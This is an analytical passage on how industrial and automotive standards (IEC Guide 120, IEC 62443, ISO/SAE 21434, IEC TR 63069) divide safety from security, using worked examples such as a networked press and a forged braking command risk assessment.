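In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin goes further and argues that probability does not belong in the definition of security risk. Ladkin was commenting on a 2017 draft of Guide 120, and objected to defining security risk the way IEC's general vocabulary defines risk, as a combination of probability and severity. Once an exploit exists, the chance of harm depends on whether somebody has the motive, skill and access to use it. Ladkin asks, for example, what the probability is that an intruder has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage. Motive, skill and access are social facts, which can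 change quickly while the engineering stays the same.

In place of probability, Ladkin proposes to record how few barriers remain between a weakness and the harm, on a scale of five levels. The press's remote maintenance software might contain a flaw that allows excessive force:

1. Nobody knows about the flaw.
2. Somebody knows about it, but nobody has an exploit.
3. An exploit exists, and its author can sell it or give it away.
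4. There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular press.
5. The exploit is inside the press and only has to run.

A press with no outside connection and strictly controlled access could stay at level 3. The assessor combines the level with the severity of the hazard. The assessor also notes whether the attack works from outside or by altering the system, and whether it needs a person to trigger it. Ladkin calls the result "possibilistic" because it describes what an attacker could do, not how often attacks will happen.

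IEC nevertheless defined risk by probability and severity in the published Guide 120. There are two good replies to Ladkin on IEC's behalf. One is that people can forecast attacks that recur. A building manager who replaces lift buttons every month has a fair idea of next month's vandalism, and theft and indiscriminately spreading malware could be similarly predictable. ISO also states that manufacturers and integrators, working with the user, can estimate how likely an attack is, although it offers no method of its own. This reply works for common, crude attacks but not for a new exploit aimed at one type of controller, and the IET considers historical data unhelpful for accurately predicting future cyberattacks.

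The other reply is that human error is not random either. Karanikas (2018) points out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* that many accidents followed deliberate actions that turned out to be wrong. Whether an operator tapes down a gate switch also depends on social causes, including deadlines, bonuses and the supervisor's temper, yet ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider the incentive to do this. If social causes had no place in an engineering estimate, much of foreseeable misuse would have to be excluded too.

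Safety engineers also deal with causes they cannot count. According to the IET, the failure figures in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 come only from hardware reliability. For software, these standards require controls on its development, and software is acceptable under them if developers have applied those controls properly. A software fault is like an unknown vulnerability in that both are mistakes already in the product. Ladkin concedes that the methods for estimating undiscovered bugs might work for undiscovered vulnerabilities.

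Ladkin is right about targeted attacks, for which a precise probability would be misleading. Unlike an attacker, an operator in a hurry does not study the second channel in order to defeat it, and neither reply removes this difference. But Ladkin still expects engineers to consider attackers. The five levels are part of a security analysis that starts from the hazards in an ordinary safety analysis and requires measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The IET has a simpler way to manage without a probability, at least when deciding how much independent checking a system needs. It suggests going mainly by the harm that could result.

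### Threats that change after the sale

A press can stay in service for decades. Its maker can predict how fast the gears will wear, but an attack that only a government could carry out one year may be within a teenager's reach the next, once somebody has published a tool for it. The IET observes that such changes can happen very quickly, and that the original design team may have moved on to other products long before. When a weakness is found, security specialists want to fix it immediately, while safety engineers want to think first, because a hurried change can introduce a new hazard.

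This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Safety engineers also monitor faults in service and compare them with their predictions. Inherently safe design, such as a gap too narrow for a finger, does not age in this way.

If the argument affects the maker's duties at all, it also tends to make them last longer. If threats change after the sale, an assessment that ends when the product leaves the factory is inadequate, and somebody has to provide updates. Users can install those updates only if the machine can accept them, and ISO advises makers to build in the means for upgrading the software, even though it treats their influence as concentrated at the time of sale.

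### Publishing hazards and hiding weaknesses

Safety depends on people telling one another what went wrong. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), by the French institute for radiological protection and nuclear safety (IRSN), explains that the nuclear industry recognised early that it needed to be open, so that an accident at one plant would not happen again at another. For security, IRSN recommends confidentiality. A saboteur who reads about a plant's protective measures knows what to overcome, and an account of a successful attack may inspire others to copy it.

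The conflict is less sharp for a press maker, who can warn every customer that the ram crushes hands, and can tell them to change the factory password without publishing a list of those who have not. The IET asks organisations to keep an open, learning culture while maintaining appropriate confidentiality, and mentions a British forum where government and industry share information about cyber threats in confidence. ISO's table describes security conditions as not shared with the user, but later in the report ISO recommends putting appropriate information on the vulnerability analysis in the instruction handbook, which does not fit the table very well.

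Secrecy therefore affects who receives which details, but a published standard can still require access controls, because the requirement does not reveal where the controls are weak.

### Maker, operator and state

Several parties must act to keep a networked press secure. ISO assigns the maker and the integrator to provide the means for upgrading software, the end user to keep the antivirus tools up to date, and all three to help separate the safety-related IT from the rest. The maker cannot fully prevent an attack if the user connects the press to an insecure network. ISO therefore concludes that no party can assign the responsibility for IT security to another, or assume that another bears all of it.

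According to IRSN, the operator of a nuclear plant cannot protect it against every malicious act alone, so the state gathers intelligence, screens people who need access to sensitive work and sends armed police if necessary. The state also sets the design basis threats, which describe the attackers that a plant's physical protection must be able to withstand. Although attackers' abilities have no obvious upper limit, the operator therefore knows which attackers to prepare for and can leave stronger ones to the state. Even so, IRSN holds that operators have prime responsibility for security as well as safety, and may not delegate it.

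A press maker usually has no such threat description to work from, and could fairly object to a duty to withstand any attacker. That is a reason to limit the duty, perhaps to attacks the maker can reasonably resist, and to make the user and the state responsible for the rest.

### Attempts to define the split

Scholars have tried to define the difference between safety and security, mostly by intent or by the direction of the harm. Burns, McDermid and Dobson used intent in 1992. According to Karanikas's summary, they class an event as a security matter if somebody intended its bad consequences, and as a safety matter otherwise.

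In 2006, Line and others distinguished safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means that the system does not harm its environment, and security means that the environment does not harm the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe this as the classical usage in critical systems such as aircraft controls. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security, repeats the distinction but notes that a security event can turn into a safety accident.

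*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) combines the two approaches. SEMA stands for two pairs of terms, system and environment, and malicious and accidental. The pairs give four combinations, illustrated here with the press.

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| System harms its environment | A worn valve lets the ram fall on an operator's hand | A worker stamps out parts for illegal guns |
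| Environment harms the system | A flood ruins the controller | An intruder erases the control software |

Nearly everyone would call the worn valve a safety problem and the erased software a security problem. The flood and the gun parts are harder to classify. If an intruder uses the controls to crush somebody's hand, the incident belongs in both malicious boxes, because the environment first harms the system and the system then harms a person.

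Karanikas objects that SEMA neglects malicious insiders, such as the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, and disasters like Fukushima in 2011, which began in the environment and badly damaged it. The objection is sound against anyone who thinks the top left and bottom right boxes cover everything, but weaker against the framework itself, which Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet designed to compare existing definitions. They applied it to power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps in how these sectors use "safety" and "security".

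Karanikas prefers to ask whether somebody intended the outcome, not just the action. This test separates an operator who tapes down a switch to save time from one who does it to injure a colleague. Institutions do not always apply it. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a plane, and Karanikas finds it strange that investigators treated the crash as a safety event.

The choice of definition matters most for the gun-maker. The case belongs to security if the two fields are divided by intent, but to safety if they are divided by the direction of harm, because a system harms people in its environment and nothing harms the system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this kind of consequence, and include harm that "rogue users" set in motion among the matters a safety analysis must consider. IRSN likewise describes the aim of nuclear safety as protection from radiological risks "whatever the cause",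 including malicious acts, but the only causes it lists for safety specialists to deal with are natural events, breakdowns, human error and industrial activity. Neither definition is wrong, but a committee can't use either to prove that malice has no place in safety.

### Separate methods or no duty at all?

The arguments from probability, time and disclosure are good reasons for separate methods. A security assessor needs a way to rate attackers, a plan for updates and a confidential channel for reporting weaknesses, and an ordinary safety assessment provides none of these. But the methods are only partly separate. *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) surveys the methods and tools that engineers in each field have adapted from the other, drawing on 201 references.

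None of these three arguments frees a maker from protecting people against attacks, because they concern only how to do that work. The argument from shared responsibility can move some tasks to the user or the state, but it leaves the maker with those that only a designer can perform, such as keeping the safety controls separate from the network. Only the legal argument would free the maker from any duty to address malice, and it would no longer apply if the law changed.

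The technical reasons for assigning malice to security specialists mostly disappear when someone uses a working product to do harm. A worker who stamps out gun parts on a press needs no exploit, so there is no vulnerability to rate, patch or keep secret, and police statistics might show how often this happens. The remaining reasons are the criminal law and the question of who is best placed to intervene. For an ordinary press, that is more likely to be the employer or the police than the manufacturer.

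## How do IEC 62443 and ISO/SAE 21434 deal with attackers?

For factories and industrial plants, IEC 62443 gives security engineers a way to rate attackers and to decide who should stop them. It is a series of standards on industrial automation and control systems, which are the controllers, computers and networks that run machines and processes. A committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) did much of the early work. According to *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443 Series Standards*, the series has use cases from more than 20 industries, and IEC recognised it in 2021 as a horizontal standard, meaning one that applies across many industries. Carmakers have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO wrote with SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial vehicle industries.

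Both standards cover attacks on a product in detail. Their definitions of an attack also determine which malicious acts they leave out.

### Owner, integrator and supplier

The introduction to part 4-1 of the series describes three roles (IEC, 2018). The product supplier follows part 4-1 and develops products, such as controllers, without knowing exactly where customers will install them. The system integrator uses parts 2-4 and 3-2 to combine products into a working installation for one site. The asset owner, usually the company that operates the plant, runs the installation under its own policies and procedures, to which parts 2-1 and 2-4 apply.

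The maker of the networked press from the earlier sections writes its control software, the integrator connects the press to the factory network, and the factory decides who gets an account.

### Zones, conduits and the risk assessment

Part 3-2 contains the risk assessment. It has seven steps:

1. The organisation identifies the system it wants to protect, with its boundary and all its access points.
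2. It makes an initial assessment of the worst that could happen if somebody interfered with the system.
3. It divides the system into zones and conduits.
4. It compares the initial risk with the risk it is willing to tolerate.
5. Where the initial risk is too high, it assesses the zones and conduits in detail.
6. It writes down the security requirements, along with its assumptions about the site and the likely threats.
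7. The asset owner approves the result.

A zone is a set of assets grouped for security purposes, for example because they are equally critical or the same people need access to them. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. IEC 62443 has separate clauses for several ways of dividing assets into zones. At the press, the integrator would separate the office computers from the machine controls, and the safety controller that reads the gate switch from the controls that set the ram's speed. A technician's laptop, wireless sensors and anything that connects through an outside network would also go into zones of their own. An intruder in the office network would still have to cross at least one conduit to reach the gate switch, and the factory can monitor or block traffic there.

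ISA explains that in the initial assessment, the assessor assumes a threat likelihood of one and looks only at the worst consequences. At this stage, that avoids the difficulty Ladkin raised about putting a probability on an attacker's motives. The detailed assessment does include likelihood, and the assessor may consider the attacker's motivation and capability, the history of similar threats, known vulnerabilities and how attractive the target is.

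The detailed assessment has thirteen sub-steps. The assessor lists the threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, then estimates the risk as if there were no countermeasures. Next, the assessor accounts for existing countermeasures, works out the remaining risk and adds further measures if it is still too high. A security level is a measure of confidence that a zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The organisation sets a target level that the products it chooses must be able to meet.

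IEC advises organisations with hazardous processes to take the worst consequences from the hazard analysis and functional safety assessments they already have. The safety engineers' list of what could explode or leak thus becomes the starting point for a security assessor, who looks for ways an attacker could bring it about. (Other documents deal with how the two teams should work together.)

The standard includes injuries and deaths among the consequences, but covers them from the organisation's point of view. IEC's example of an impact is a spill that costs the company a $100,000 fine and $25,000 for the clean-up. Harm to people living nearby enters this calculation only through the fine.

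### Secure development in part 4-1

Part 4-1 contains eight practices for the supplier. The supplier:

- assigns responsibility for security and protects its own development environment and private keys;
- specifies security requirements, including a threat model for the product;
- designs the product with several layers of defence;
- writes the code to secure coding rules and reviews it;
- tests the product, partly through simulated break-ins and with testers who have some independence from the developers;
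- receives, assesses and deals with reports of weaknesses;
- checks security updates and delivers them on time;
- tells customers how to configure the product, manage accounts and dispose of it securely.

These practices draw partly on safety engineering. IEC took much of part 4-1 from an ISA certification scheme, whose sources included IEC 61508 and a standard for aircraft software.

Part 4-1 uses the term "abuse case" for a test that simulates an attack, often based on the threat model. The tester tries to make the product fail, although the term could easily suggest somebody abusing a working product. A team testing the press would try to get past the login, but would not check whether an authorised worker could stamp out gun parts.

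IEC states that the requirements apply to the developer and maintainer, not to the integrator or user. However, the supplier must describe the protection it expects the product's surroundings to provide. If the maker of the press assumes that the control room will be locked, it must tell the factory, which might otherwise leave the room unlocked.

In March 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to align the European edition with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the cybersecurity of digital products. The draft, IEC (2026), adds a practice on security risk management and a definition of "intended use", a term safety engineers have used for decades. It also defines a threat scenario as a description of how a threat that exploits one or more vulnerabilities could trigger a harmful incident, so every threat scenario must involve a vulnerability. Comments were due by 5 June 2026,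 and a standards catalogue lists publication for August 2027.

### The TARA, with a forged braking command

The central method in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, including spare parts, if their development or modification began after August 2021. It does not prescribe particular technology. It also does not cover systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers, although an analyst may consider them.

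An analyst begins with an item, a component or set of components that carries out a vehicle function such as braking. In the invented example below, a car's computer can apply the brakes without the driver, for example to avoid a collision. The ratings follow the example scales in annexes G and H of the standard.

**Assets and their properties.** The analyst lists the assets and the properties of each that need protection, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the example, the asset is the message that tells the brakes to act. Its integrity matters most because the brakes should respond only to genuine, unaltered requests.

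A **damage scenario** is an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. Road users include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners. In this example, the car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, a lorry runs into it, and a passenger dies.

**Impact rating.** The analyst rates the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The death makes the safety impact severe. The financial and operational impacts might be major, since the owner loses the car, and the privacy impact might be negligible.

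*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262-3, a part of the functional safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262-3 is the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 26262 grades severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries or injuries that the victim may not survive). A safety rating of "severe" in the TARA corresponds to S3.

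The rest of the safety method is harder to apply to attacks. Under ISO 26262, engineers also rate how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. The TARA instead combines severity with the feasibility of an attack, which makes sense because an attacker can wait until the car is on a busy motorway.

A **threat scenario** is a potential cause of the compromise that leads to the damage. In the example, somebody forges the braking request, so the message loses its integrity.

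An **attack path** is a set of deliberate actions that makes the threat scenario happen. In simplified form, the attacker takes control of a component with an outside connection and sends the forged request from there. A real analysis would name every component along the way and usually contain several paths. The analyst can work down from the threat scenario or up from known weaknesses.

**Attack feasibility.** ISO/SAE 21434 leaves open how to rate attack feasibility and gives three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for five things an attacker needs. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the point scale. The method uses it as follows.

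| Factor | Assumption in the example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted information | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 18 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The forged command scores 18 points, so its feasibility is medium. If several paths led to the same threat scenario, the analyst could use the rating of the easiest path.

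**Risk value.** The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5. Companies may use their own formula or matrix. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, give the standard's example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
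| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged braking command therefore has a risk value of 4 for safety. The financial and operational values are 3, and the privacy value is 1. In a similar example from the standard, a forged signal switches off the headlamps at night and the car hits a tree. That example also combines severe impact with medium feasibility and has a risk value of 4.

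**Risk treatment.** The manufacturer can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Here, it could avoid the risk by removing the outside connection, or reduce it by having the brakes check that each request is authentic. If that check raised the time an attacker needs from one month to six, the time factor would rise from 4 points to 17 and the total to 31. Feasibility would then be very low and the risk value 2, the lowest this matrix allows for severe harm. If the manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records its reasons in a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor.

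### How reliable is the number?

The risk value can depend on the method. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack with a public catalogue of attack patterns instead of the standard's example scales, and got a risk value of 3 rather than 4. In another case from the standard, in which an attacker floods the car's internal network with messages, both methods gave 2. Marques and colleagues suggest that their lower value for the headlamp attack may be more realistic, but comparing two cases cannot show which method is right.

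Breier and Hou find a more serious problem with attacks that require physical access to the car. The simplest of the standard's three example methods rates feasibility only by how remote the attacker can be. An attack over a network is rated high and one that needs physical access is rated very low, whatever the car's protections. A forged braking command would have a risk value of 5 if sent over the network but only 2 if sent by somebody who plugs a device into the car, even if the manufacturer had left a service port unprotected.

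A second example uses the exploitability formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and has the same defect. Every physical attack counts as very low, because it can score at most 0.91 and the very low range extends to 1.05.

The points method avoids this, but its result can change even if the car does not. Suppose somebody publishes a working method for the attack on the brakes. The next attacker might need only a week (1 point), moderate skill (3) and public information (0). If the opportunity and equipment stay the same, the total falls from 18 to 9, feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5. Breier and Hou rated one attack that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses. It received all four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker and the state of knowledge.

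They propose that analysts assume a component cannot resist a physical attack until there is evidence that it can. This rule is sensible, particularly because safety certification is no substitute for such evidence. Researchers have succeeded with this kind of attack even on microcontrollers that are certified to the highest safety level in ISO 26262 and use two processors to run the same program and compare the results.

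An attack becomes easier once the instructions are public, and the rating should reflect that. The jump in the rating after publication is therefore less of a defect than Breier and Hou's criticism might suggest. To keep risk assessments up to date, ISO/SAE 21434 requires continual monitoring and vulnerability management until the manufacturer ends cybersecurity support.

### UN Regulation No. 155 and the second edition

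ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but a United Nations regulation gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow it. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle to obtain type approval, the official permission to put a type of vehicle on the market. ISO/SAE state that manufacturers can use the standard to set up such a system. ISO is also working on *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, in which parts of the audited system are based on the processes in ISO/SAE 21434.

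According to Breier and Hou, an annex to the regulation lists threats and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer's assessment must consider. These include theft of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development and manipulation of the electronic hardware. A manufacturer that rated the feasibility of all physical attacks as very low would find it hard to reconcile this with the annex.

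BSI's catalogue page for *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) lists the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 as current but under review. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so it is unlikely to appear before 2029. The group has decided to keep the scope and structure, so the standard will still exclude systems outside the vehicle. It plans to add more guidance and at least two worked examples, so that companies do not treat a single one as a blueprint.

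Two companion documents, ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477, have delayed this work. PAS 8475 covers how rigorous a manufacturer's security work should be and how difficult an attack should be once protections are in place. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected date for both, but in October 2026 Breier and Hou still described PAS 8475 as under publication.

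### A malicious driver in an intact car

Suppose a driver deliberately steers a car into a crowd. Nobody has tampered with the car, and the steering, brakes and software all work as the manufacturer intended.

When a driver deliberately runs over people in a crowd, the result fits ISO/SAE 21434's definition of a damage scenario, because the people are road users and being run over is an adverse consequence involving a vehicle. But a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) also needs a threat scenario, which the standard defines as a potential cause of "compromise of cybersecurity properties" of an asset. The driver compromises none of these properties, since every steering command is genuine and comes from the person who is supposed to give it. The standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario, so the driver's actions don't count as an attack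 either.

ISO/SAE 21434 defines cybersecurity as the condition in which assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios, so a car could have perfect cybersecurity and still be an effective weapon.

The general explanation in clause 4 of ISO/SAE 21434 ties the analysis to damage from "the compromise of cybersecurity" of the vehicle's systems. Malicious intent is part of that explanation, but it is not enough without a compromise. An analyst might still add "lawful use" to the list of cybersecurity properties, because the standard says only that they "include" confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard also gives misuse as an example of a weakness, but there it means a flaw in an operating process or procedure. An owner who plugs an untrustworthy gadget into the car might create such a weakness, which counts as a vulnerability only if somebody can exploit it as part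 of an attack path.

The safety analysis does not include the driver either. ISO 26262 deals with protecting people from malfunctions, according to *ISO/SAE 21434* by the software company itemis, and nothing in this car malfunctions. ISO 21448 does not require a malfunction, but it would exclude this driver's conduct as feature abuse. Cities put up barriers against such drivers, but none of the three standards gives carmakers a corresponding task, so a carmaker could follow all three conscientiously and never discuss the case.

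Part of the same crime falls within the TARA if the driver tampers with the speed limiter before driving at the crowd, because the tampering is an attack on the product. Breier and Hou note that owners who attack their own cars are in scope, though they may seem not to be, when other people suffer, for example because the owner has defeated a speed limiter or disabled a safety monitor. Overriding the automatic emergency brake by pressing the accelerator hard is not an attack if the manufacturer designed the car to allow it, so the distinction depends on the design, as with the lock on the press.

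### Insiders and authorised users

An attacker in ISO/SAE 21434 is any person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, so it can be someone who is allowed near the car. The points scale takes account of this access. Breier and Hou give a workshop a moderate window of opportunity, worth 4 points, and an owner an unlimited one, worth 0. A thief who would have to remove and replace a component unnoticed gets 10. They also examined ten published attacks on vehicle components, and in seven the attacker used a mechanism for debugging, programming, start-up, diagnosis or updates. Developers and mechanics need many of these mechanisms for legitimate work.

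A mechanic who loads altered brake software to injure a customer is therefore easy to classify, because the software loses its integrity. It is harder to classify someone who misuses a legitimate function with a valid account. Suppose a car rental company can remotely immobilise its cars when customers stop paying, and an employee uses this function on a car travelling on a motorway. The employee is authorised to use the system, the command is genuine, and the car carries it out correctly.

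An analyst could say that the car's engine has lost availability, which is a cybersecurity property. Another could say that nothing has been compromised, but the first reading is better because the definition of a threat scenario does not require unauthorised access. The first reading also leads to a useful remedy, which is that the car could refuse the command unless it is stationary. This would protect the customer from a careless employee too. But part of the attack path runs through the rental company's server, which is outside the standard's scope.

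| Act | What it compromises | Within the TARA? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a braking command | Integrity of the command | Yes |
| A mechanic loads altered brake software | Integrity of the software | Yes |
| An owner disables the speed limiter, then drives into a crowd | Integrity of the limiter | Only the tampering |
| A rental employee immobilises a moving car with a valid account | Arguably the availability of the engine | Arguably, but not the server |
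| A driver steers an intact car into a crowd | Nothing | No |

IEC 62443 is somewhat more open to treating insiders as attackers. Part 3-2 defines cyber security as protection of a computer system against unauthorised access or attack, which seems to describe outsiders, but the threats it lists include people who, "contrary to security policy", block access to data or destroy, disclose or change it. The data can be the settings of a control system, so an operator with a valid account who raises the temperature of a reactor to injure colleagues fits this description if the plant's policy forbids the change. The plant's owner therefore partly determines, through its own policy, which insiders the assessment covers.

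The same reasoning applies only partly to the worker who makes gun parts. If the worker loads an unapproved program into the press to make them, this changes control data contrary to policy, and the change might show up in a log. If the worker uses an approved program for a bracket that happens to fit a gun, no data changes. The factory could still call poor supervision a vulnerability, because IEC's definition includes weaknesses in how an organisation operates and manages a system. But it would also need a security policy that bans making gun parts, since a vulnerability must allow somebody to violate the system's integrity or the policy. Even then, IEC defines a threat by its effect on the organisation's operations and assets, so assessors would more readily count the scandal for the factory than the harm to the person shot.

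## How do IEC TR 63069 and joint methods connect safety and security?

A chemical plant's safety engineers may follow IEC 61508 to make sure a shutdown system acts when the reactor overheats, while its security engineers follow IEC 62443 to protect the same system from intruders. A measure that suits one team can interfere with the other's work. The main guidance on coordinating them is IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a 30-page technical report.

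The committee that wrote IEC TR 63069 worried about attacks on safety functions because more and more plants had network connections, many of them wireless. It had to decide whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate", according to the introduction to the European edition, CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020). The committee chose cooperation between separate teams. It defines the "safety domain" as the work assigned people do under IEC 61508, and the "security domain" as the work assigned people do under IEC 62443. A single controller can therefore belong to both domains. Engineers call this kind of coordination throughout a system's life co-engineering.

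### Words with two meanings

Safety and security teams can easily misunderstand each other when they use the word "integrity". In IEC 61508, safety integrity is the probability that a system performs its safety function when it should. In IEC 62443, integrity is the correctness of the system and its data, and often just protection against unauthorised changes. Told that a controller has "lost integrity", a safety engineer may suspect a worn part, while a security engineer may suspect an intruder.

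The numbered levels are also easy to confuse. A safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, while a security level describes how effective the countermeasures for a zone or conduit need to be. A gate switch with safety integrity level 3 therefore doesn't automatically need security level 3.

CENELEC and IEC deal with ambiguous terms by adding "safety" or "security" in angle brackets after them, and by listing the two series' definitions side by side in a table. The table has five definitions of "security" from IEC 62443 and none from IEC 61508, so they recommend a sixth, from IEC Guide 120, which defines security as a condition in which protective measures ensure "inviolability from hostile acts or influences".

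The table has only 12 terms, by the count in Ladkin (2018), *"Protected" Environments*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin's own project had found 68 terms with more than one definition, although it also searched Guide 51 and a draft of Guide 120. The project reported this to IEC in a comment on a draft, and Ladkin believes somebody filtered it out. A later post on the same list, *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, counts about 60 such terms in the two series alone, about half of them with definitions that differ moderately or significantly. On that count, IEC left out more than a dozen terms that could cause real confusion.

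### The security environment

IEC TR 63069 is built around the "security environment", in which all the relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, quotes clause 4.2, which describes it more fully as all the countermeasures needed to protect the safety functions while they operate. These include measures at the outer boundary, controls on how different units interact, and measures inside each unit. At the chemical plant, they might be a firewall between the offices and the reactor controls, a rule on which computers may contact the safety controller, and a lock on its cabinet. IEC adds that a security environment is not the same as a zone in IEC 62443.

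As Ladkin reads it, the procedure has four steps. Security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures, which make up the security environment. Safety engineers then do their own risk analysis, assuming that security is assured, and the rest of the development follows from that analysis.

Ladkin mainly objects that nothing in this procedure checks whether the security assessment is complete. Ladkin prefers the approach of ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, whose version of a security environment lists the threats, the possible attackers and the assumptions about how people will use the product. A safety engineer can at least see which threats are missing from such a list.

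Ladkin gives the example of a control computer and a turbine placed in separate buildings to limit the damage if the turbine destroys itself. Cables and repeaters carry messages between the buildings. An engineer who assumes that the link is secure will add a code that detects random transmission errors, but may see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept and alter the messages. The error code does not reveal the change, because the employee can calculate a new code to match the altered message.

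In another post to the list, titled *IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2019) argues that the definition describes something everyone would like to have but doesn't help anybody build it or prove that they have it. Thomas compares this to defining a "magic money tree".

The best defence comes from a member of the working group, writing for himself and not for IEC. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019) discusses fellow engineer David Mentré's example of a networked railway interlocking, which stops signals from sending two trains onto the same track. An attacker who can overwrite its software can make it do anything, including cause a collision. Mentré asked how anyone could build a safe device without assuming that countermeasures keep such an attacker out.

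The disagreement is easier to judge with a little arithmetic. The overall chance that a safety function fails when needed is

P(failure) = P(failure if secure) × P(secure) + P(failure if breached) × P(breached).

Suppose the reactor's shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 when nobody has interfered with it, and always fails when an intruder has. If an intruder has interfered with it on 1 demand in 1,000, the system fails on about 11 demands in 10,000 overall, eleven times the rate the safety engineers calculated.

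Hunter argues, much as Ladkin does about security risk in general, that nobody can supply a probability for an intrusion. The usual rule in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident, is to treat an unknown probability as 1. Under that rule, if an attack could disable the shutdown system, the system's calculated probability of failure would be 1, however reliable its parts were. Assuming effective countermeasures sets the probability of a breach to 0 instead, so safety engineers can work on the part they can calculate.

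This is reasonable if everyone treats the result as conditional. A claim of "one failure in 10,000" is honest only if it includes the condition, such as "provided that nobody can reach the controller from the office network", which somebody can then check each year. Ladkin is right that the procedure needs such a check, and Mentré is right that safety engineers cannot do without the assumption.

### The guiding principles

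The dispute over the security environment is mostly about the first of Clause 5's three guiding principles. Under this principle, countermeasures should protect safety systems from threats, and evaluations of safety functions should be "based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". Hunter accepts that IEC could have phrased this better, and takes the principle to mean that a system is not safe unless it is secure. Ladkin (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, replies that some of Hunter's colleagues in the working group mean exactly what is written, and believe that safety and security evaluations should have nothing to do with each other. Hunter declined to answer for them, and wrote in a follow-up post (2019) that the two sides "need to have a conversation".

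The second principle protects security from being weakened by safety measures. Hunter gives two ways an interlocking's safety arrangements could let an attacker in. Operators may keep emergency keys and passwords that an attacker can also use. Safety engineers may also delay a software update to keep the system stable, which leaves a published weakness unfixed.

The third principle is that security measures should not compromise safety. After an update, security software might wrongly block a legitimate command as an attack. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, might trigger a safety function on a live railway, and an expired password might lock staff out in an emergency.

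A few months before the technical report was published, Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, asked how security engineers will know which of their countermeasures might make the system less safe if safety engineers can ignore security. The third principle covers this danger, but it can only work if the teams share information. For example, a security engineer who doesn't know that operators have 90 seconds to act on an alarm will not see why a 60-second login matters.

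In most cases seen by Bishop, of the consultancy Adelard, the safety and security assessments are so separate that the safety assessor cannot see the security recommendations (*Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, 2019). This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but the first principle does the most harm under this arrangement.

Hunter would like to integrate the two kinds of risk management but considers it impractical. Hunter explains that clause 6 therefore describes an interaction between safety and security work instead of a single process. CENELEC and IEC recommend activities for each stage of the life cycle, and clause 7 places the safety and security assessments within a higher-level risk assessment, with a trade-off analysis for cases where they conflict. Clause 8 adds preparing for and handling incidents. In Hunter's rough account of the exchange,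 the safety engineers identify the worst that could happen if a safety function failed, and the security engineers show that their countermeasures are adequate for that consequence. The safety engineers can then continue on that basis.

### Clause 7.4: misuse on one side, malice on the other

Clause 7.4 is titled "Malevolent and unauthorized actions". CENELEC and IEC divide it between the safety and security teams, labelling "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as safety and the "prevention of malevolent and unauthorized actions" as security.

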